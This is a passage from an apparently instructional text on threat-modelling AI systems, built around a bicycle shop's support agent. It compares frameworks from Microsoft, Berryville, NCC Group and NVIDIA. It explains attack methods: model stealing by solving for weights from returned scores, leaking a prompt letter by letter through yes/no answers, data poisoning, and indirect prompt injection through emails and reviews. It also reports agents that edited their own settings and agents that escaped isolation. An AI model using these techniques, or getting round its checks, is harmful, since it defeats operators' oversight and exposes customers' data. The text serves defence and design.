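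The second group of questions covers harm to customers, whether physical, psychological or from a leak of personal data. Marshall and colleagues ask what it would take to trick the service into shutting out legitimate users. In one of their examples, trolls misuse a word until the system bans it, and people whose name is that word lose access. They also ask what damage a stolen copy of the model could do, and whether an outsider could find out that a particular person's record was in the training data. Three of the eight questions in this group mention trolls or bad publicity, which reminded Shostack of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users taught it to post abuse. He was surprised by how little the questions covered bias, such as face recognition that works less well for some races.

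The remaining questions are about who supplies the system and who builds on it. Microsoft sells access to models, so Marshall and colleagues worry about customers who build harmful products on them, such as a deepfake generator that relies on Microsoft's face recognition. They ask which partners have access, how quickly the company could cut them off, and how it checks the data and ready-made models it gets from others. They also recommend collecting news stories about attacks on similar products, because many attacks work on more than one type of model. The bicycle shop, by contrast, is a customer building on someone else's model, so its owner mainly needs the question about ready-made models.

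Shostack also objected that a long list of review questions suggests a security adviser turns up just before a project goes live. He would put the questions in the future tense, so that a team asks how it *will* know about poisoned data, and he added a question about what the team will do to add each new data source. A shop that asked this would have stopped to think before a developer added customers' reviews to the prompt.

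### Data poisoning and model stealing

For each threat, Marshall and colleagues give a description, countermeasures, a severity rating and the nearest equivalent in ordinary software, so that security engineers can relate it to threats they already know. They considered data poisoning the greatest threat to machine learning at the time and divided it into two variants. The table shows both variants and the entry on model stealing.

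| | Targeted data poisoning | Indiscriminate data poisoning | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Corrupts training data so that the model gets chosen cases wrong | Ruins the quality of a whole dataset | Rebuilds the model by sending permitted queries and recording the answers |
| Example | Submitting an antivirus program as malware, so that a detector learns to block it | Breaking into a trusted website from which a company copies data on oil futures | Copying a spam or malware filter in order to practise getting past it |
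| Countermeasures | Daily checks for shifts in the data, validation of inputs, removal of samples that make the model worse, combining models trained on different samples, learning methods that tolerate bad samples | The same | Less detail in the answers, rejection of badly formed queries, rounded confidence scores |
| Nearest older equivalent | An intruder who keeps a foothold inside the network | A logged-in user who disables a valuable system | Unauthorised access to valuable data (marked with a question mark) |
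| Severity | Critical | Important | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise moderate |

Model stealing works because every precise score reveals a little about the model. Suppose a spam filter checks an email for n words, adds up the weights of those it finds, adds a constant, and converts the total t into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Anyone who sees p can calculate t = ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives a linear equation in the n weights and the constant. With n + 1 suitable emails, an attacker can solve for the weights and the constant, so 1,001 such emails are enough to steal a filter that checks for 1,000 words. Rounding p makes the equations inexact, so the attacker needs more emails, but theft is still possible.

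A large neural network can't be solved with such simple algebra, but an attacker can still train a substitute on the recorded answers and use it to prepare attacks offline, where the victim can't notice. Outsiders never see the scores from the shop's injection classifier, but a sender can infer a yes-or-no answer for every email from whether the agent replied within a minute or a member of staff replied the next morning.

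"Neural net reprogramming" is the closest of the eleven threats to prompt injection. In this attack, a specially crafted query gets a model to do a task its makers never intended. Marshall and colleagues treat this as abuse by a customer and recommend stronger authentication and closing the offender's account. Neither measure would stop indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never queries the model.

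### Nine components and 78 risks

McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) wrote *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* to help machine learning avoid a mistake from the early years of software security, when companies fixed one bug after another without addressing the designs that kept producing them, a habit known as "penetrate and patch". Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* noted that most earlier work on machine learning had likewise focused on protecting systems already in operation.

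The Berryville group divided a generic machine-learning system into nine components, of which four are processes and five are things. They matched these components to Google's translation model to show that the division fits a real system.

| Component | Kind | In Google's translation system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Thing | Google's internal datasets, Wikipedia articles, news sites |
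| Dataset assembly | Process | Pairing sentences in two languages and splitting words into pieces |
| Datasets | Thing | A training set and a test set |
| Learning algorithm | Process | Two connected neural networks, one to read the source sentence and one to write the translation |
| Evaluation | Process | Scoring translations of the test set until the scores are consistent |
| Inputs | Thing | Sentences to translate |
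| Model | Thing | Millions of learned numbers, plus settings |
| Inference algorithm | Process | The Google Translate service |
| Outputs | Thing | Translated sentences |

Each of the 78 risks has a label that gives its component, a number and a short name. For example, alg:1:online is the first risk for the learning algorithm. A system that keeps learning while in use may drift, or attackers may nudge it in the wrong direction. The shop's planner doesn't learn in this sense, but attackers can use its customer notes to influence it in much the same way.

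Under data:1:poisoning, McGraw and colleagues tell engineers to consider "what fraction of the training data an attacker can control". This is more useful than a general warning because a team that knows its sources can estimate the fraction. They also note that an attacker can poison any of the first three components, or several at once, so a team that guards only the finished dataset may act too late.

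The risk raw:8:looping, "Model confounded by subtle feedback loops", concerns output that comes back as training data. The example is Google Translate, which supposedly learned from web pages it had translated. McGraw and colleagues call this a rumour when they describe the risk but a fact when they list the countermeasure, so it is weak evidence, though the mechanism is plausible enough. Their countermeasure is "Look for loops in data streams and avoid them." The shop's owner could look for loops in an agent but could hardly avoid them.

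Of the 78 risks, 46 belong to the first five components and so arise before anybody uses the model. This reflects the group's belief that data matter more to security than the learning algorithm. The countermeasures are covered in less detail than the risks. Only four of the thirteen risks to raw data have their own countermeasure, and the general advice for the rest includes "Protect your data sources if you can."

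### Overlapping entries and too many of them

Shostack also reviewed this list in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He couldn't work out which problems belong under data confidentiality and which under storage, since bad storage puts confidentiality at risk, among other things. He also found that the entries differ in kind. Text encoding looked to him like something an attacker could do, storage like something that could go wrong, and the legal entry like a consequence of something going wrong. The legal entry includes cases where a person demands that a company delete their data, but the only sure way to remove it from a model may be to retrain the model from scratch.

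Mixing causes and effects can lead an analyst to count one problem twice or to address an effect but not its cause. Shostack thought that analyzing the data flows would have reduced the overlap but added repetition. He saw the list as more an analysis than a tool for doing one, and he compared it to a library, whereas STRIDE is closer to a memory aid. He expected specialists in machine-learning security to get more out of the list than data scientists or general security staff, and he pointed out that a trial could settle whether engineers could use it.

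McGraw and colleagues had already conceded some of this. They called their list "somewhat dauntingly large", admitted that they had written it mostly to organise their own thinking, and expected it to be useful when people applied it to a specific system. The institute adapted the list to language models four years later, but this shows only that the institute itself could reuse it. Shostack withdrew his complaint that nothing connected the group's top ten risks to the 78 after finding that the text does connect them.

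The list's length is a problem even if every entry is clear. An analyst who went through all 78 risks for each of the bicycle shop's four trained models would have to write 312 answers.

Software can generate entries much faster than people can read them. In 2020 the security researcher Johann Rehberger analysed Husky AI, a system he had built to recognise huskies in photographs, and wrote about it in *Threat modeling a machine learning system* on his blog, Embrace the Red. He drew the system in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which proposed 96 threats. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take eight hours. Rehberger found them repetitive and says engineers often complain about the noise, but he still valued the tool because it brings up problems people might not think of.

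He then brainstormed with STRIDE around six assets, including the training images, the stored model and the login keys. His appendix describes the 19 threats he considered most significant, and he chose nine to try as attacks. Three involve searching for pictures that the model gets wrong, or altering pictures until it gets them wrong. The other six, such as altering the stored model or planting malicious code in a software library, are ordinary break-ins aimed at a machine-learning system. Marshall and colleagues had similarly written in 2019 that attacking the software beneath a model was still easier than attacking the model itself.

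Rehberger's choices depended on facts the tool could not have had. He accepted the risk that somebody might read the stored model because he would have published it already if the file had not been too big for GitHub. He marked poisoning through users' uploads as not applicable because the system doesn't learn from them. Classifying the threats also took judgement. He put doctored pictures under spoofing in the main text but similar attacks under tampering in the appendix. Since he planned attacks only for the nine, we can't tell from the exercise whether he discarded anything that mattered.

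### Risks inside a model that somebody else trained

Rehberger could inspect every part of Husky AI because he had built it, but the owner of the bicycle shop can't do that with the planner. The Berryville group addressed this problem in its second analysis, dated 24 January 2024 in Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *BIML Results*. The analysis identifies 81 risks in language models. Of these, 23 lie inside what the group calls the black box of the foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build on. McGraw and Farrow (2024), in *Interview with Gary McGraw*, explain that the box contains four of the original nine components: dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. The company that makes the model controls all four.

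The group's top risk is recursive pollution, a larger version of the loop in the 2020 list. Language models fill the web with text, some of it wrong but confidently worded, and the next models learn from the web. In Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, McGraw compares this to a guitar feeding back through an amplifier. An analyst who draws only one company's system will miss this loop. For example, the shop could add to the pollution by publishing the agent's replies as a Q&A page, even if its own diagram had no arrow from that page back to the planner.

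McGraw told Dark Reading, for *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), that the developers of these models make decisions about risk for users who don't know what the risks are. It is also hard for users to choose a safer supplier because, according to the abstract of *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), reproduced on jmason.ie, they have no useful metrics for comparing models.

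The group concludes that governments should regulate how companies build foundation models, and it offers regulators a suggestion for each of the 23 risks. McGraw has in mind a label like the ingredient list on a can of food, showing data sources and fine-tuning methods. He grants that this would not explain how a model arrives at its answers. It would also miss some data poisoning, since the label would list a Wikipedia page that an attacker had altered simply as Wikipedia.

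An analyst with a review due on Friday can't wait for regulation, but can attack the model and see what happens. McGraw warns, "You cannot pen test your way to security." He is right that a test without findings proves very little, as the arithmetic for the shop's twenty tries also shows. A test that does find something is still useful, and the rate at which the planner follows known injections is one of the few facts about it that the owner can measure.

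The limits that ordinary code places on the shop's tools also help here, because they apply whether the planner was misled by a hostile email or by a trap in its training data. They matter more because, as Apostol Vassilev of NIST told Dark Reading, practically all existing defences for models were "limited and incomplete".

Some of the 23 risks remain because ordinary code can't detect whether the planner learned its advice on brake pads from bad training data. For these risks, the analyst can record the model's name and version, what the owner asked the vendor, and any reply.

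The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) returns to the lack of useful metrics and argues that benchmarks can't fill the gap. It cites UC Berkeley research reporting that an agent can get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing a single task. The institute compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, and recommends cleaning up training data and examining how developers work. A buyer who follows this advice would pay less attention to the model's score and ask how the vendor checks its data, but would depend on the vendor to answer truthfully.

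### Starting from assets

Microsoft changed its approach more than the Berryville group did. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues began with attacks on data. In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft tells teams to begin with what they want to protect, including users' safety, users' trust in the answers, private data, and the integrity of prompts and of an agent's actions. Microsoft thinks teams often neglect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. It also wants teams to decide early which actions the system must never take.

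This would have changed the analysis of the shop's agent. The ten flagged flows show what an outsider could influence, but the planner could also misread an article without any outsider's involvement, and a customer could then fit the wrong brake pads. The misinformation entry in OWASP's list points to this danger, but an analyst who had written "customers' brakes" at the top of the page would be less likely to overlook it.

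All eleven threats in the 2019 document involve an attacker, while the 2026 guidance also covers accidents. Users may overestimate the system, use its answers for purposes its designers never considered, or accept mistakes because the design makes them hard to spot.

The countermeasures have changed too. Many of those from 2019 were ways to train a more robust model or filter its training data, which don't help a company that buys its model. Microsoft now recommends measures such a company can apply, including minimal access to tools, lists of permitted sources, human approval for irreversible actions and checks on output before data leave the system. It advises rethinking any feature that a team can't defend without unacceptable harm to someone. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* notes that these measures slow responses and add development, logging and review work.

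The February guidance has no numbered list of threats, so it is harder to use as a checklist. A team that knows what it wants to protect still has to work out how that could be lost. *Complete AI threat modeling* refers developers of agents to OWASP for this. It advises developers of generative AI applications that handle sensitive data to isolate all outside input from the system's instructions. It refers them to the 2019 document by Marshall and colleagues, but that document contains nothing about system instructions.

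## Privilege boundaries: NCC Group's method of treating the model as an attacker

A company that can't inspect the model it buys can still work out how much damage a hostile model could do in its place. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, Brauchler (2024) turned this idea into a method he calls Models-As-Threat-Actors for NCC Group, a consultancy that tests clients' systems by attacking them. The analyst draws the architecture, replaces each model with an attacker who has the same access, and asks what that attacker could reach. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (2025), his slides for the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler also allows a narrower version that replaces only the models that receive untrusted data.

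The table applies the full version to the shop's agent as it was before the owner added the login and the other limits.

| Model replaced | Access it holds | What an attacker in its place could do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The whole prompt and all four tools | Look up any customer's address, email it out, and pay refund after refund of up to 200 dollars |
| Summariser | Reads finished conversations, writes customer notes | Plant text that the planner will read at the customer's next contact |
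| Embedding model | Reads queries and articles, returns numbers | Make the search return the wrong article |
| Injection classifier | Reads every email, returns a score | Let every hostile email through, or send every honest one to staff |

The taint calculation showed which parts an outsider can influence. Here the analyst assumes that the influence is complete and asks, for example, whether a hostile summariser could write in any customer's notes or only in those of the customer it has just dealt with. That depends on whether the summariser or ordinary code supplies the customer's number. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* recommends that ordinary code look up such values and keep them away from the model. The method gives little credit to protective models, as the classifier's row shows. If the shop is safe only as long as the classifier works, it fails the test.

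### Four attack scenarios

Brauchler's example system keeps protected data on a server behind an internal interface. Users can reach only an outer interface, which limits what they can request. The outer interface also passes their text to a language model, which can call the internal interface directly. Brauchler describes four attacks on this design.

The first is privileged access, in which the attacker gets the model to fetch or change data that the outer interface would refuse. For example, the attacker might exploit a model that can read several customers' data at once because it compares financial records. This crosses the boundary between the user and the internal interface. The control is to give each of the model's calls only the rights of the user it is working for. NCC Group warns against writing a separate permission check for each function, because a developer will eventually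 forget one and leave that function open to everybody. It prefers that the surrounding code attach the user's session token, the proof of login that the browser also sends, so that a call without a valid token fails. The shop's order lookup works this way once customers have to log in.

Response poisoning crosses the boundary between users. It can happen in what Brauchler calls a persistent world, where one user's text can reach a model that is serving another. His example is a hostile review that reaches the bicycle shop's assistant while it summarises reviews for a shopper. The control is to split the work between two models. A "code model" reads only the shopper's request and leaves a placeholder for the summary. Ordinary code sends the reviews to a "data model" that has no tools, then replaces the placeholder on the shopper's screen with that model's summary. The code model is never given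 the summary, even in later turns, because a hostile review could have made the data model write a new injection into it. A hostile reviewer can still make the summary false, but can do nothing worse.

Because of this split, the code model can't identify the pump when the shopper says "I'll take the one they liked". Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* lets the data model pass back a number or an item from a fixed list, provided that ordinary code checks it. In his slides, the data model can pass back a raincoat's identifier but not the reviewer's praise for it. A hostile review could still make the data model select the wrong raincoat, so the shopper has to confirm the purchase.

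Brauchler also describes two more elaborate designs. In an orchestration tree, a top model passes each task to a specialised model and never reads that model's output. If untrusted text reaches the top model by mistake, the attacker gains access to every tool below it. In a state machine, the application makes different tools available at different stages of a conversation, and users get frustrated when the tool they want belongs to a stage they don't know about.

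His third scenario is poisoned training data, which the Microsoft and Berryville lists also cover. The poisoned data crosses the boundary between those who can write to the data and the company that trains on it. Only that company can apply controls such as write permissions and validation, so the shop's owner has to rely on limiting the model's access. The owner should use the full version of the method, because the narrower version would skip a model that reads only articles by staff, even if its training data had been poisoned.

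In the last scenario, the attacker targets the model's own assets, such as secrets in its prompt, facts it memorised in training, its access to internal interfaces and the computers it runs on. The boundary lies between these assets and the user, and the simplest control is to give the model nothing that the user isn't allowed to have. Filtering the output for a secret password works badly because the model can spell the password one letter at a time or encode it.

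Even a model that may only answer "funny" or "unfunny" to users' jokes can leak its prompt. An attacker submits a "joke" that tells it to answer "funny" if the prompt's first letter lies between A and M. Five such answers can identify any of 26 letters, since 2^5 = 32, so extracting a twelve-letter password takes at most 60 jokes if the model always answers correctly. It won't, but the attacker can repeat the questions. For the other assets, Brauchler recommends treating internal interfaces as if they were public and limiting computing time. No architecture fully prevents model stealing, because the service has to give users the same answers that an attacker needs to copy the model.

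### Why the method needs no success rate

A finding is any action that the model's access allows but that the author of its least trusted input could not take without the model. If there are no such actions, an attacker who fools the model gains nothing, however often the attack succeeds.

The definition of U follows the rule from Willison's exchange with Bista, which Brauchler states in similar terms in his slides. A \ U changes only when somebody changes the model's access, its inputs or the rights of the people who write those inputs. A success rate, by contrast, must be remeasured for each new model, and a clever new wording can quickly make it obsolete.

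The drawback is that A \ U is rarely empty for a useful agent. Even with the login and the other limits in place, the shop's agent can grant a refund, while a customer can only ask for one. The refund tool therefore remains a finding, and removing it would defeat the agent's purpose. Brauchler writes in his slides that a model exposed to untrusted data should neither read from nor write to sensitive resources, though he had acknowledged in 2024 that a model that only takes in and returns text is of limited use. Where a design can't keep an exposed model away from sensitive resources, NCC Group falls back on having a person confirm each change.

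Developers can treat a model as hostile and still use it. Brauchler gives the example of a factory where a model shuts down production when it detects danger. He would keep the model and add fixed checks that stop the machines under known dangerous conditions, whatever the model reports. He worries less about false alarms, because the harm is lost production hours and the factory can adjust the model until they are rare enough.

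The analyst still has to rank the findings. Brauchler's slides suggest a matrix with a column for each source of the model's input and a row for each destination of its output. Each cell names the harm someone could do at the destination by controlling the source. For the shop, the cell for emails and the refund tool would contain "undeserved refund". The cell for help articles and the refund tool would contain "not applicable", since only staff write the articles. The matrix doesn't rank the harms, but the owner can, for example by putting a leaked address, which nobody can take back, above a refund of at most 200 dollars. To choose between two findings of similar severity, the owner would want to know how often each attack succeeds, which the method was meant to avoid estimating.

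NCC Group bases its advice on tests of dozens of AI applications, a service it sells, but it doesn't report how many of the applications its designs protected, or against which attacks. The claim that the designs work in practice is unsupported without those results, though the argument about access still holds.

### The model outside the trusted computing base

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and other organisations, starts from the same assumption but draws on the older field of operating system security. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's security rules to hold. It includes a reference monitor, which permits or refuses each action according to those rules. The paper puts the model outside this base. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*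 (2025), including the model would make the whole system's guarantee statistical, because a model trained never to do something will still refuse only with some probability, which depends on the input.

In the shop, the trusted computing base consists of the login, the checks in the order lookup and refund tool, and the software they run on. The planner may attack these parts as well as misuse them. The refund tool has to safely handle a request for minus 50 dollars, just as an operating system has to safely handle any request from a hostile program.

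The researchers analyse eleven published attacks on agents and mark which of five principles each one violated.

| Principle | What it requires | In the shop | Attacks, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | The lookup returns only the customer's own orders | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | Untrusted parts can't alter the trusted computing base | The planner can't edit the refund limit | 2 |
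| Complete mediation | Every request passes the reference monitor | No second route to the payment company avoids the refund checks | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Data doesn't reach places the rules forbid, even indirectly | One customer's address never appears in a reply to another | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | The approver sees the customer's own words | 2 |

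One attack made a coding agent edit its own settings file, which violated tamper resistance. Another sent secrets out through a harmless-looking network command that the agent could run without approval, which violated least privilege.

All eleven attacks violated information flow, so this principle doesn't distinguish between them. In each case, an outsider's text influenced an agent, which is close to the definition of a successful injection. The counts also depend on judgement, since the paper's text lists more violations than its table for two of the attacks. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Rehberger's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also one of the paper's listed affiliations. Every attack in the sample succeeded, so the exercise shows that the principles describe known failures well, but not what share of future attacks they would stop. The researchers call several of their proposed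 defences incomplete.

They also see obstacles to applying these principles to agents. An Android developer knows what an app is for and can request fixed permissions, but a general-purpose agent gets its task from what the user types and may discover halfway through that it needs another file. A language model could write new permissions for each task, but then the rules would again depend on a model. Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" are also hard to enforce because the reference monitor receives only a tool call containing text and has no fixed definition of "sensitive". A developer also can't simply forbid an agent to follow instructions it finds in data, since it may have to follow a manual to use an unfamiliar service.

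Information-flow control refines taint by giving each source its own label and restricting where data with that label may go. Nobody yet knows how to trace labels through a language model, so the cautious rule is to give its output every label its inputs carry. Soon every piece of data carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The shop has the same problem, since thirteen of its fifteen parts are tainted. One proposal is to test whether an input affected the model's action by removing that input, running the model again and checking whether the action changes.

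Most of these obstacles hardly affect the shop, because its agent does one job and the owner can write the rules once. But even a perfect check of each request can miss a harmful series, such as ten refunds that are each within the limit. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that security depends on an agent's behaviour over time, so checking single actions is not enough. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues define a policy as a test of each step together with the steps before it. The shop's monthly refund limit is a simple policy of this kind.

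### Should a robust model count as a control?

If the planner resists nearly every injection, it seems odd to analyse it as though it resisted none. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attackers had to make the model take a harmful action and, usually, hide this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

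Newer models have done better still. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker has a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

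Such rates don't carry over from one setting to another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one had succeeded rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered that 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate without safeguards would have reached 98% after 20 attempts, because 1 − 0.822^20 ≈ 0.98. Evidently some attacks nearly always fail while others succeed within a few attempts, so the owner can't calculate the risk over many attempts from the rate for one.

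Even a competition with thousands of attempts is only a rough guide to the security of a deployed system. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the conversation and told them exactly which action to aim for, which makes attacks easier than they would be against the shop. But the attackers couldn't reply after the model answered, whereas a customer writing to the shop can.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defences, but rejects using it as the only barrier. Language is ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what the user authorised, and an attacker can keep changing the wording. Attackers have also defeated a model and its guard model together. The researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. They are extrapolating from a long run of broken defences, and the Opus 5 results give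 some reason to doubt the conjecture. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) supports the more modest claim that the model shouldn't be the only barrier. The most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, so looking for suspicious strings isn't enough. For example, an email that falsely claims a colleague has already approved a refund may contain nothing for a classifier to catch.

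Another objection is that ordinary controls may also fail as models become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared service for software packages to communicate and reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No outside attacker was directing them. The researchers reply that the service let requests bypass the checks, so the designers had failed to achieve complete mediation. That is true, but the same could be said of almost any escape after the event. The reply would be more convincing if analysts had found the route beforehand.

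The evidence for controls outside the model has gaps as well. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular test of agents, require a change of plan or permissions. A defence that fixes the plan at the start therefore lowers an agent's test score only slightly, but it may prevent the agent from completing real work.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) sensibly recommends fixed controls for every property that developers can state outside the model, and model-based defences for the remaining risk. The shop can use a fixed rule to cap a refund at the price of the order, but it can't write a rule that establishes whether a chain really arrived broken, so the planner or a member of staff decides that.

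Brauchler and Xiang disagree about whether a second model should help with such decisions. Brauchler says developers should never use one language model to validate another's output, because an injection can fool both. Xiang and colleagues would allow it if the second model receives only a few structured fields and answers one narrow question. This condition removes much of the danger Brauchler describes, because an attacker has little room to write instructions when the model receives only the price, the delivery date and a reason chosen from a list. However, the model also has less information to go on.

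An analyst can therefore record the success rate next to a finding, with the model's version and the test setting, and use it for ranking without closing the finding. If the published figures applied to the shop, an attacker who sent 15 emails seeking an undeserved 200-dollar refund could expect 0.02 × 200 = 4 dollars with Opus 5 and 40 dollars with GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the monthly limit caps the loss, a robust model makes the attack hardly worth the trouble, and lying about a broken chain would probably pay better. A 2% rate would still be too high if the order lookup still gave out strangers' addresses, because a patient attacker could keep trying and would need only one success to get an address.

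## Loops and untrusted data: NVIDIA's autonomy levels and Singapore's taint tracing

Most of the protections considered for the shop limit what the planner's tools can do. The owner could also limit how freely the planner chooses among those tools. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* grades AI systems from 0 to 3 by how much a model decides which steps the system takes. NVIDIA uses the scale to judge how hard it is to trace where untrusted data can go.

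### Four levels of autonomy

| Level | How the system chooses its steps | NVIDIA's example | A version for the bicycle shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one call to one model | A hosted service that runs a single model | A model rewrites a staff member's draft in a friendlier tone |
| 1 | Several calls follow in an order fixed in advance | A chain that screens possible drug molecules | The system always searches the help articles and then writes an answer |
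| 2 | A model chooses between routes at set points | A pipeline that answers questions from a company's documents | A model sorts emails into three kinds, each with its own fixed steps |
| 3 | A model freely decides when and how to call tools, revises its plan and decides when to stop | BabyAGI, agents that operate a computer | The present support agent |

The definitions leave a small gap between levels 1 and 2. NVIDIA mentions a security product that sends files to different models depending on file format. The route depends on the input, which rules out level 1, but ordinary code chooses the route, whereas at level 2 a model does. An analyst can safely treat such a product as level 2 because its designers know all the routes.

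In its early work on securing agents, NVIDIA found that the risk lies mostly in the tools, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean more danger. An agent with no tools for sensitive or physical actions poses mainly a risk of misinforming people, however complicated its workflow. By this reasoning, a level 3 agent that searches the shop's help articles all day and displays what it finds is safer than a level 1 chain that reads an email and then pays a refund.

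NVIDIA contrasts its scale with one from the AI company Hugging Face, whose single rating combines the model's freedom with the power of its tools. That rating gives a quick impression of the overall risk, but two systems with the same rating may need different fixes. NVIDIA considers the two separately because an attack needs both a way for hostile data to enter the system and a harmful effect for that data to trigger. The owner of the level 1 chain can remove either one, for example by keeping the email out of the refund decision or by limiting the refunds the tool can issue.

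NVIDIA classes a tool as potentially sensitive if it needs the user's delegated authority or changes something physical. Sending an email, making a purchase and moving a robot all count. The definition is broad, but it rightly covers the shop's reply tool, which could leak a customer's address.

### Listing the paths

A level 1 system has only one path, which an analyst can easily trace. At level 2, the paths branch but never return to an earlier point, so the analyst can list them all, although nobody knows before a run which one the system will take.

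Suppose the shop replaced its agent with a level 2 system in which a model sorts each email as a question, a return or a complaint. For a question, the system searches articles and replies. For a return, it looks up the order, and then the model chooses between a refund and a replacement. Complaints go to staff. Only one of these four paths, the refund, pays out money. The owner can examine that path closely and spend much less time on the question path, where a hostile email can at worst produce a bad answer.

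At level 3, the path may return to the planner after every tool call. According to NVIDIA, the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, in theory without limit, so analysts generally can't list them in advance or predict which one a given input will trigger.

Level 2 differs from a loop in its fixed order of steps, rather than in the number of paths alone. A level 2 system with ten choice points in a row and four options at each has 4^10 paths, or about a million, the same as a ten-step run of the shop's agent. But if a step always runs before the customer's text arrives, that text can't influence it, whichever path the system takes. In a loop, a tool that ran before the hostile text arrived can run again afterwards.

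NVIDIA describes taint tracing at level 3 as "almost intractable" in the general case. The calculation is easier than that suggests, because an analyst can quickly find the tainted parts of a cyclic system by following arrows instead of listing paths. But the result may be of little use, since it may include nearly every part, as it did for the support agent.

NVIDIA's scale also misses some loops because it defines each level by what happens after a single user request. For example, a level 1 assistant might always read a customer's notes, answer the question and then update the notes. NVIDIA says that level 1 and 2 systems contain no loops, which is true within each request. But the notes written on Monday are part of the input on Thursday, so hostile text in them can pass through the assistant again at each visit. An analyst who has assigned a system to level 1 therefore still has to check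 its memory and any other place where it stores its own output.

### Controls for each level

For level 0, NVIDIA recommends only the usual security for a web service, since the model's output triggers no further action. For level 1, it recommends tracing the data by hand and ordering the steps to keep untrusted data out of sensitive tools.

For example, the shop might have a weekly job that reads the latest reviews, chooses products to discount, changes their prices and writes a newsletter. A hostile review could influence the prices. If the job instead chose the discounts from sales figures and changed the prices before reading the reviews, the same review could still spoil the newsletter but couldn't affect the prices. The only drawback is that the shop could no longer discount a product because reviewers dislike it.

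At level 2, the analyst lists the flows, finds the ones that may carry untrusted data into a sensitive tool, and tries to remove them. If that fails, the team can sanitise the data by removing or neutralising anything hostile in it. The remaining option NVIDIA gives is to have a person approve the action just before the system takes it.

NVIDIA says that teams usually can't rearrange a level 3 system to block the dangerous flows. It calls for sanitising untrusted data as the system retrieves it and for taint tracing while the agent runs. If a team can do neither, the last resort is to require approval for every sensitive tool.

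Sanitising is the weak point in this advice. NVIDIA attributes prompt injection to language models not separating instructions from data, yet it makes sanitising mandatory at the level where models have the most freedom, without explaining how to sanitise a paragraph of English. Ordinary code can check a price or a date, but it can't confirm that a customer's description of a broken chain contains no instructions the planner might follow. Free text should therefore count as sanitised only when the owner has replaced it with fixed fields. Text that has only been filtered should stay tainted.

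The advice also treats a system as having one autonomy level, but a designer can give different jobs different levels. The shop could let the planner answer questions freely but not handle refunds. Customers who want a refund would log in and fill in a form that accepts only an order, an item and a reason from a list. Ordinary code would pass the form to the refund tool, and the planner's only role in refunds would be to send customers a link to the form.

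This change removes the arrow from the planner to the refund tool on the diagram and adds the form as a new source. The big loop shrinks from thirteen parts to ten. The refund tool and the approval page leave it and form their own small loop, because large refunds still go to a member of staff and come back. The order database also leaves the big loop, because only the refund tool wrote to it, but it remains an untrusted source because of the delivery notes. The form is untrusted too, so the refund tool is still tainted by the strict definition. But an outsider can now influence it only by picking items from lists, and no wording in an email can start a refund. The drawback is that a customer who has already explained the problem in an email must also fill in a form about it.

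### Marking a run as it happens

NVIDIA defines taint tracing as marking an execution flow that has received untrusted data, then either blocking sensitive tools or requiring a person to reauthorise them. The mark can be more precise than a diagram because it depends on what the system has read, while a diagram shows only what the system might read.

Suppose staff can also give instructions to the shop's agent, and one of them asks it to refund a parcel that never arrived. The run begins unmarked. The planner looks up the order and gets back the price, the date and any delivery note the customer left. If there is no note, the run stays unmarked and the refund goes through, but if there is one, the planner has read untrusted text, so the run is marked and the refund has to wait for approval.

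If 20 of 100 such refunds a day have delivery notes, staff would need to approve only those 20. An analyst relying on the diagram alone would have to require approval for all 100, because it shows the arrow from the order database whether or not an order has a note. The owner could improve the system further by having the lookup omit the note for refunds, which don't require it.

The same rule doesn't help with customers' emails. Each of these runs starts with an untrusted email, so it is marked before the planner takes its first step. Applied strictly, the rule would require approval for every refund and reply, and the agent could only draft them. The login and the limits on each tool suit this case better because they reduce the harm a marked run can do.

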